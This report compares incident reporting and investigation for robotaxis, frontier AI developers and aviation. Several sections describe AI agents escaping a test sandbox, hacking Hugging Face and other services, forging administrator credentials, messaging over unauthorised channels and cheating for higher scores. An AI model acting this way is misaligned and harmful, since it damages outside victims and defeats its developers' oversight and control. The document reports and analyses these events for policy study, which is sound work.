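Rates based on very few crashes are also unreliable. Cruise described the October crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. If such injuries happen independently and at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one injury in 200 million miles to one in 900,000. Cruise's record up to that night was therefore too short to show whether its cars were safer for pedestrians than human drivers or much more dangerous.

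NHTSA made Cruise report its miles by postal code, but has not required this of every company covered by the standing order. The crash counts have other weaknesses. NHTSA found that companies had sometimes mislabelled driver-assistance systems as full automation, and vice versa. Because the 2025 amendment exempted some minor crashes, the number of reports could also fall even if cars became no safer.

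### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes its own mileage and crash rates. It analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

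With that much driving, error in the human benchmark is a bigger worry than chance. The benchmark is an estimate of how often people would have crashed on similar roads. People do not report every minor crash, and city streets differ from the national average, so analysts have to adjust the estimate, and Waymo has an interest in how those adjustments turn out. But even if the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, Waymo's cars would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes. The benchmark would have to be more than five times the correct figure to erase the advantage.

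There is much less evidence on deaths. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so 270 million miles of average driving would lead to only about three deaths. An average over all roads can also hide a fault that appears only in particular places, such as roadworks, and it leaves out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash.

### Recalls as acknowledgement

When a manufacturer recalls a vehicle, it must describe the defect and the planned fix to NHTSA. Robotaxi companies usually run their own fleets, so the fix may be a software update that no passenger notices. The public filing is often the company's clearest statement that its system contributed to a harm.

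The day after the San Francisco crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". A month later, Cruise recalled all 950 of its driving systems. It told NHTSA that after some collisions the software could make a car pull over when it should stay where it was, and that this had played a part on 2 October. Cruise's first two crash reports had left this out. By the time of the recall, NHTSA had opened an investigation and the DMV had suspended the company's permits.

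Some of Waymo's recalls gave the public more timely information than others. In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 cars whose software could drive them into gates, chains and similar barriers, but it had updated the fleet to fix the defect months before the public learned of it. In December 2025 Waymo issued another recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded further violations after an earlier software update, so admitting the fault and sending out a fix had not ended the problem.

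By 30 November 2026, Waymo had announced two more recalls on a single day. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that the company did not yet have a fix for one of them. Announcing a defect before fixing it is riskier for a company's reputation, but it gives regulators and passengers information while they can still act on it.

### California's freeway ban

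Regulators sometimes act without waiting for a crash. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA told self-driving car companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). That month the Trump administration was also working on new requirements for how the cars behave on the road (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026).

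On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The restriction applied to both the company's commercial and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to get past police who were holding back traffic. The department called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

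Waymo said that none of these events caused a collision or an injury. If so, the federal order did not require Waymo to report them, because it covers only crashes. The same gap appeared in 2023, when NHTSA opened an investigation of Cruise based on four incidents, two of which had become known only through social media. A rule that also required companies to report driving into a closed road or obstructing the police would cover more near misses, but it would have to define those events precisely enough for companies to count them the same way.

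The DMV's order applied only in California, but Waymo suspended freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). It was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had stopped Waymo's freeway service in California. No regulator had ordered the wider pause, which suggests that Waymo did not think the problem was confined to California's roads.

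## Voluntary disclosure: what AI companies have told regulators and the public

NHTSA can penalise a robotaxi company for omitting the most serious part of a crash from its report because a federal order lists what the report must contain. No comparable federal order covers the companies that build the most capable AI models. California was the first state to legislate, and its law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York and Illinois followed with laws that take effect in January 2027. Most of what the public knows about AI agents harming outsiders therefore comes from companies that chose to publish it, or from the victims.

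### What developers have to report

The three state laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each law requires them to report any "critical safety incident", a term all three define identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

A California report can be very short. The law requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's regulator will be able to write more detailed rules, and its fines start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for repeat violations (DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois will have similar fines for large developers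 and, from 2028, will also require them to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The EU asks for much more. actlegal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists nine items, including the chain of events, a root cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses. The company files an initial report, updates it every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final version within 60 days of resolving it. This schedule comes from a voluntary code of practice, but the duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" is binding. The European Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

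| Law | In force | Who receives the report | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | AGORA |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | DWT |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | 72 hours | Levi and colleagues |
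| EU, AI Act | Already in force | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | actlegal |

California's 15-day reporting period starts when the company discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the period can start once the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, so the company cannot delay the report by waiting for certainty. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

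SB 53 also restricts what companies say voluntarily. A developer in California can stay silent, as Cruise could with reporters, but it may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards for the test and confined the agents to a "sandbox", an isolated computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and searched for the answers to the test. They inferred that Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, might have them.

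According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They were fully autonomous, and nobody had told them to attack another company. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to customers. The other, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage.

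### Why the law may not have required a report

The shared definition of a critical safety incident has four parts, and the first three depend on someone being hurt or on enormous damage.

- **Access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury.** Weights are the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Nobody was injured in the break-in, so this does not apply.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It does cover cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so the break-in was the right kind of event but far too small. Hugging Face's chief executive later asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources, and even that is a tenth of the threshold.
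- **Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.** OpenAI had arguably lost control of its agents for more than a week, but again nobody was hurt.
- **Deception of the developer.** The model must use deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

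Only the last part could cover the break-in, and all of its conditions must be met. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the agents might have deceived OpenAI, or might simply have used every means available to solve the task. OpenAI later reported that agents had forged administrator credentials for its own systems and exchanged messages through a channel it had not meant to give them, which makes deception easier to argue. OpenAI could still argue that forging a credential deceives a computer rather than a developer.

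The exception for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI. The company designed its test to elicit hacking skill against set targets, not an escape from its own controls. It has also since revealed that the unauthorised messages began in May during training runs, outside any evaluation.

Arnold and Llerena considered the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to meet. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities adds something to the risk, and this incident fell far short of mass injury. But OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and wrote that its models were reaching a level of capability "that could allow for real loss of control". A regulator could cite those statements against the company. By the end of August the argument for a duty to report was stronger than in July, though still open to dispute.

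If SB 53 applied, OpenAI had 15 days from when it linked its agents to the break-in, until about 4 August, to report it. By then it had already published more information than the California form covers. The public cannot obtain the state's records to check whether the company also filed a report, and SB 53 requires the yearly incident summary to omit companies' names.

The EU's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit better because it does not depend on injuries. However, the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. This exemption may cover the prototype, but it is harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol.

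Arnold and Llerena object that the state laws make reporting depend on facts a company often cannot know until someone has investigated, such as whether a model deceived it or whether the risk of catastrophe has risen. They argue that the purpose of a report is to get that information to the government. They would instead require a report when an event is unexpected, shows advanced ability in a dangerous field such as hacking, or exposes a failure of safety or security. To reduce the burden, they suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports.

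A wider trigger would have covered the break-in. But it would be harder to enforce, because whether an event was "unexpected" depends on what the company expected, and outsiders rarely know that.

### The bills in Congress

Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would set national standards for transparency, audits and incident reporting, and would override state laws on those subjects. As introduced, it would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Losing control of a model would count as one even if nobody was hurt, so the bill would probably have covered the break-in. But it would require little more detail than California does, and it would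 not let the regulator demand documents.

A separate House bill, introduced in June, would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, including one with incident-reporting rules for developers of advanced AI. None had reached the House floor by 17 September, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Bills that have not become law by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

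### Who told whom in July

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack. It published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, within days of the attack. The company had detected the intrusion itself, closed the flaws that let the attacker in and told law enforcement. It determined from a log of more than 17,000 events that AI agents had carried out the attack, but it did not know which model they ran on.

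The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security team to strange activity on the company's network, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July the team found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had found the address of one of OpenAI's servers during its own investigation.

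On 21 July OpenAI (2026) published its first account, headlined "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The headline did not identify whose models had caused the incident, but OpenAI acknowledged in the text that they were its own. Its early explanation was that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives wanted more detail and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and asked them for "radical transparency", including releasing details for others in the industry to study (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*).

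On 28 July OpenAI added that its agents had got into four accounts on four other online services during the same incident. The agents had used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and had only read the contents of the other two. Agents had also accessed "a few accounts" during other evaluations.

The same update corrected the first account's description of the prototype as a "pre-release" model. OpenAI said it had never intended to release the prototype, and that "no models planned for upcoming release were involved in exploiting Hugging Face". A month later the company disclosed that agents running on a third model, from the same family as its forthcoming Astra, had gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. That model had not attacked Hugging Face and was not itself due for release, so the July statement was accurate. But a reader in July could easily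 have concluded that nothing closely related to OpenAI's next product had misbehaved.

### What OpenAI added in August

In early August, two OpenAI researchers told an audience at Black Hat, a security conference, that the models had gone unsupervised as early as May and had begun hacking OpenAI's internal systems during training, according to a newsletter by Gravestein (2026). Until then, the public account had described a test that went wrong in July.

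The full technical report followed on 26 August. It was more than 30 pages long and included a dated list of events. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, published their own findings on the agents' behaviour the same day. OpenAI's report also covered events not included in its July account. In May, for instance, agents in an unrelated research project found access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI found no evidence of a link with the July attack.

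In its summary of the report, OpenAI described the events and attributed them to four patterns of misalignment: cheating to earn a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Many agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check how they had found it.

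OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not run its usual monitoring on these tests and that staff had not passed on early warnings to the people who could have acted on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused mainly on those warnings. Unlike Cruise in its first crash reports, OpenAI published facts that reflected badly on it, though only five weeks after its first statement.

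### Medicare, a German website and 19 cases

OpenAI was much slower in another case. In June 2026 one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

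The gap may mean that OpenAI did not notice the breach until September, in which case its detection failed and a stricter reporting deadline would have made no difference. If OpenAI knew earlier, a deadline could have helped, but only if the law covered the event. The American definition probably would not have, since the effects were minor and nobody was reported hurt.

In another case, involving a German website, outsiders found the problem. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The public learned of many of them months after they happened, but publishing them still gives other developers examples to check against their own systems. Readers cannot tell from the number of cases how often OpenAI's agents misbehave without knowing how many runs the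 company searched and how thoroughly.

### Anthropic's search of old tests

On 30 July, Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, published a report on its search of about 141,000 evaluation runs. Both companies have disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported in December 2026.

Searching a known number of runs lets a company calculate how often incidents occur, which can't be done from NHTSA's crash totals alone because they lack a denominator. A large search is also more likely to include rare failures. If one run in 50,000 ended with an agent attacking an outsider, a company could run tens of thousands of tests without seeing it, but 141,000 runs would contain about three such attacks.

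Such a search finds only what its tools can detect. When OpenAI searched its records, it used what it had learned from the break-in to make its monitoring software better at spotting that kind of behaviour. A search before July with the older software might have missed some of it. A search limited to evaluations would also have missed the first signs at OpenAI, which appeared in training. The number of cases a company finds this way is best read as a minimum.

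### How voluntary the disclosures were

In its July statement, OpenAI described the attack on Hugging Face and then said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". But according to its technical report, the alert of 19 July came from the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network, which had played no part in the attack. Hugging Face had found and stopped the attack days earlier. OpenAI did find the four other accounts itself, during its review, and Anthropic searched its old tests for incidents.

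OpenAI told Hugging Face about its involvement a day before it told the public, which gave the victim a chance to compare evidence. It also promised to keep notifying the owners of the other services directly, but the July update did not promise to notify the people whose accounts the agents had used. The Australian government heard of the breach only after about three months.

OpenAI's first statement was voluntary, though Hugging Face had already announced the attack and gone to law enforcement. Hugging Face also held evidence that pointed to one of OpenAI's servers, and might well have identified OpenAI before long. OpenAI could still have stayed quiet while it consulted its lawyers, but it went public within a day of making the connection. The later updates came after rivals, journalists and the victim had asked for more. Anthropic published nine days after OpenAI's statement, when every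 large developer had a good reason to check its own tests.

Only the August report fully explained the causes. Hugging Face could explain how the agents got in but not why they had attacked, because OpenAI held the records of their reasoning. A law that relied on victims to report would have the same limitation.

### The reasons for waiting

OpenAI said in July that it would publish a technical report after completing its review with outside advisers. It also had to give software vendors time to fix flaws its agents had discovered, since publishing the details too early would have helped other attackers. These are good reasons to withhold technical details, but weaker reasons to withhold dates or the fact that in late May an internal team had seen agents getting onto the internet without permission, since neither would have been much use to an attacker.

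Legal risk may have added to the delay. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its evidence, according to Gravestein, and California sued the company in November. OpenAI's technical report describes the security firm CrowdStrike as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel". Companies often hire investigators through their lawyers so they can keep the findings out of court. OpenAI published a detailed account anyway, but the public cannot tell what it left out on legal advice.

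OpenAI's technical report came five weeks after its first statement. That compares well with the EU's timetable, which allows five days for an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach and 60 days after resolution for the final one. The delay in the Medicare case is harder to defend. Unless OpenAI learned of the breach only in September, it could have warned the Australian government months earlier without finishing an investigation or publishing anything.

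## Finding causes without assigning blame: aviation and self-driving car investigations

OpenAI investigated its own agents after the Hugging Face break-in and decided for itself what to publish. After a fatal plane crash, a government body runs the investigation, and international rules require it to look for causes and leave others to decide who was at fault. American investigators apply the same principle to self-driving cars.

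### What Annex 13 rules out

SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) reproduces the no-blame rule, paragraph 3.1 of Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Under the rule, a country can still prosecute a pilot after a crash, but any judicial or administrative proceedings about blame must be separate from the investigation, according to ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015).

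Several countries may take part in one investigation. According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, these include the country where the manufacturer assembles the aircraft, and a country whose citizens died can send an expert to visit the scene and receive the final report. Under these provisions, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) worked on two Boeing crashes that Indonesia and Ethiopia were investigating.

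### How an NTSB inquiry runs

Congress separated the Board from the Department of Transportation in 1974 so that it could examine regulators as well as companies, according to Airways. The Board has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms.

The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* describes the usual stages of an investigation, which can overlap. The Board hears of an accident and decides whether to investigate. Its staff collect facts at the scene, analyse them and draft a report. The Board's members then vote on the probable cause and safety recommendations, and afterwards the Board presses the recipients to adopt the recommendations.

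The Board borrows technical staff from companies and public agencies under what it calls the "party system", because it cannot do all this alone. It has fewer than 100 investigators and responds to more than 1,200 aviation events a year, according to the Arnolt Center's *Fly By*, a work of journalism that questions how much the agency relies on outsiders. The investigation of a major air crash can involve more than 100 specialists from as many as a dozen parties, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*.

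The manufacturer usually knows the machine best and may have the most to lose from the findings, so the Board limits what parties do. Their experts work under the Board's staff and check the factual reports, which go into a public file. NTSB's *The Party System* explains that they take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report, although they may submit proposed findings, which also become public. A manufacturer could still influence which facts the investigators think to look for. RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, a study that the Board's chairman requested, recommended strengthening the party system and expanding the statement of causation.

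US law bars anyone from using any part of the Board's report on an accident as evidence in a civil lawsuit for damages from that accident. Lawyers can still read the public file and build a case from their own evidence. The Board describes the ban as covering civil suits and does not mention criminal trials. The Board does not investigate crimes itself.

It also cannot make anyone follow its recommendations, including airlines, manufacturers and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation.

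### What the software did on the 737 MAX

Two pilots flew the 737 MAX, so it was far from autonomous, but one piece of software could move the tail without a command from either of them. Boeing had given the plane larger engines than earlier 737s had, and tests showed that these engines tended to lift the nose further when it was already high relative to the oncoming air. Boeing added the software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose back down.

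NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how MCAS worked. When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and one of the plane's two sensors reported too steep an angle to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. The pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later. A single bad sensor could therefore make it push the nose down repeatedly on a plane that was flying normally.

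The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight the sensor read about 20 degrees too high, and MCAS began lowering the nose. A third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit recognised what was happening and helped the crew, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote. The captain switched off the electric trim, the motor that moves the stabiliser, and the crew flew to Jakarta adjusting the stabiliser by hand. After landing, he told an engineer about three of the warnings he had seen.

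The plane stayed in service after this near miss. On 29 October 2018 it took off with a different crew and the same fault. MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the pilots fully corrected all but the last few of these movements. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On 10 March 2019, shortly after an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa, one sensor began to read 59 degrees higher than the other. MCAS lowered the nose twice, and the crew then appear to have switched off the electric trim. But the stabiliser was already holding the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. Based on the flight data, they seem to have switched the electric trim back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS activated again and the plane dived, killing all 157 people on board.

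### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It classed the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could overcome it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls and would follow a memorised procedure. According to the House report, Boeing allowed four seconds for a successful response.

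Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the bad sensor. On the real flights, the bad sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Unlike the test pilots, who had one problem to solve, the airline pilots had to work out which of several alarms mattered. The House report cites a 2016 dissertation that found pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after a sudden shock.

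Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they followed FAA guidance. The Jakarta Post (2019) reported that Indonesia's investigators told the victims' families the assumptions matched industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect". The investigators added that the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training had made it harder for crews to respond.

Boeing had followed the guidance, and an inquiry into who broke the rules might have ended with that finding. The NTSB treated the guidance itself as a danger because manufacturers were still using it to certify other aircraft. It addressed all seven of its recommendations to the FAA.

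### Why the first crash did not prevent the second

The two crashes were 132 days apart. Eight days after the first, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about faulty sensor readings, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Both documents described how the nose might drop and told pilots to follow an existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser, without naming MCAS. Pilots received written instructions but no formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

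A cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed was inoperative on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing had known this since August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020, according to the House report. It told the FAA and its customers only after the Lion Air crash.

The FAA completed a risk analysis on 3 December 2018. Roll Call (2019) reported that the analysis projected at least 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if nobody fixed MCAS. That is about one crash for every 320 aircraft. The FAA did not publish the analysis and let the planes keep flying until three days after the second crash.

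Even that projection may have been optimistic. The FAA assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). If crashes rise in proportion to the share of crews who fail, a 10% failure rate would mean about 150 crashes. Of the three crews in the NTSB's account, two lost their aircraft, and the crew that landed safely had an extra pilot. Three flights are too few to calculate a rate, and investigators may never hear of crews who handle a fault easily, but these flights did not support the FAA's assumption of a 99% success rate.

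The response to the first crash thus relied on pilots to recognise the fault quickly and run the right checklist, although the crash had given the FAA and Boeing strong reason to doubt that they would. Even a better final report would have come too late to prevent the second crash. Indonesia published its report, which listed nine contributing factors, on 25 October 2019, seven months after that crash (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). The essential fact about the sensor was known within days of the first crash, but only a regulator could have grounded the fleet because of it.

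Investigators disagreed about the pilots' role despite the ban on blame. Ethiopia's final report, released in December 2022, gave the probable cause as MCAS's repeated nose-down commands after a false sensor reading, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB had commented on the draft that the crew could have recovered the plane by following existing procedures. When Ethiopia left those comments out, the NTSB took the unusual step of publishing them itself (NTSB, 2022). Ethiopia's government owns the airline and Boeing is American, so each country's investigators put more weight on the other country's failings. Both conclusions could be right, since the plane should never have put the crew in that position even if they could have recovered it.

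### Tempe: the last 5.6 seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit and killed her. The software was driving, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the approach from the car's own records.

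| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, outside the car's path | The car continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | No response |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | No response |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, outside the car's path | No response |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around her |
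| 1.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path | A one-second pause began, with no emergency braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path | An alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No new classification | Vasquez turned the wheel |

The radar detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never recognized that she was walking across the road. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it also discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object, often a stationary one.

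The car detected her early enough to stop, even within the limits Uber had set on its braking. It was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 metres a second. Uber capped its braking at 7 metres per second squared and also capped how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits the car needed roughly 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before it reached her. It detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact, but calculated that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

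Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. During the pause, the software did not warn the driver. If a collision was unavoidable after the pause, the software would not brake hard just to lessen the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. That left Vasquez as the only safeguard, and she had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

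### Probable cause and recommendations

The Board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of drivers and its failure to guard against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The Board attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

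Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department were parties to the investigation, but the Board still criticised Uber and the department. Neither Vasquez nor Herzberg's family was listed as a party.

None of the Board's six recommendations concerned Vasquez. The Board asked Uber to finish building a safety management system, Arizona to review companies' plans before allowing tests, and the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same. It also asked NHTSA to require safety assessments from companies before they test on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments.

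Uber had already changed its software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to allow hard braking to soften a collision. It had also put a second employee back in each car, a position it had cut less than five months before the crash, and begun monitoring drivers' attention in real time. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the Board that the new software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the original impact. This is the company's estimate of its own product's performance, but it is consistent with the braking calculations above.

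The Board had less influence over the regulator, NHTSA. The Board asked for a response within 90 days, and NHTSA (2020) replied in 86. NHTSA's 2021 standing order requires companies to report crashes, but it does not provide for checking their safety plans beforehand.

NHTSA investigates for a different purpose, because it can act on a defect. On 6 November 2026 it opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the company's recall over cars passing stopped school buses had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date by which Waymo said it had fully deployed the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo had reported no collisions. The NTSB could investigate the same events and explain why the fix failed, but it could not require Waymo to issue another.

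### One conviction

The criminal case over Herzberg's death ran separately from the Board's inquiry, as the no-blame principle requires. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), the local prosecutor's office passed the case to a neighbouring county because it had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign. On 4 March 2019 that county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She sent the case back and recommended that the police commission an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see.

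Polk made her decision eight months before the Board published its findings about Uber's safety culture. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family, so their claim did not lead to a ruling on the company's conduct either.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car alone, and that a crash was bound to happen eventually. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only".

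The guilty plea also meant that no trial settled what Vasquez was looking at before the crash. The Board found that she was looking towards her personal phone, which was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said that she was reading a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone, while the show played on the passenger seat. If they were right, Uber's messages helped to distract the person it relied on to prevent a crash.

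### The argument for separating cause from blame

The case for the Annex 13 rule can be set out in five premises:

1. The people and companies closest to an accident know things that investigators cannot easily learn from anyone else.
2. They will hold some of this back if others can use it against them.
3. Accidents usually have several causes, some of which involve no wrongdoing, so an inquiry that is looking for a culprit will tend to miss some.
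4. Punishing one person leaves the other causes in place for whoever does the job next.
5. Courts and regulators can decide who was at fault using their own evidence, so little is lost by keeping that question out of the safety inquiry.

If all five hold, safety investigators should find causes and leave fault alone.

Confidential reporting by pilots also rests on the premise that people hold back information when they fear blame, but this matters less when a machine has recorded its own actions. Uber gave the Board a comprehensive set of data from the car, and any fear of legal action would not have changed what the car had recorded. A company can still withhold records, though, and investigators need people to explain why engineers chose a one-second pause, because sensor data cannot show that.

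Investigators can also learn about such decisions without promising not to assign blame, by demanding documents that reveal what people might not have volunteered. The House committee, which was openly looking for failures by Boeing and the FAA, received about 600,000 pages of records. They included emails from June 2016 in which a Boeing employee asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down. In another exchange, an engineer wrote that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", meaning with the stabiliser badly out of position, but he saw no other safety problem.

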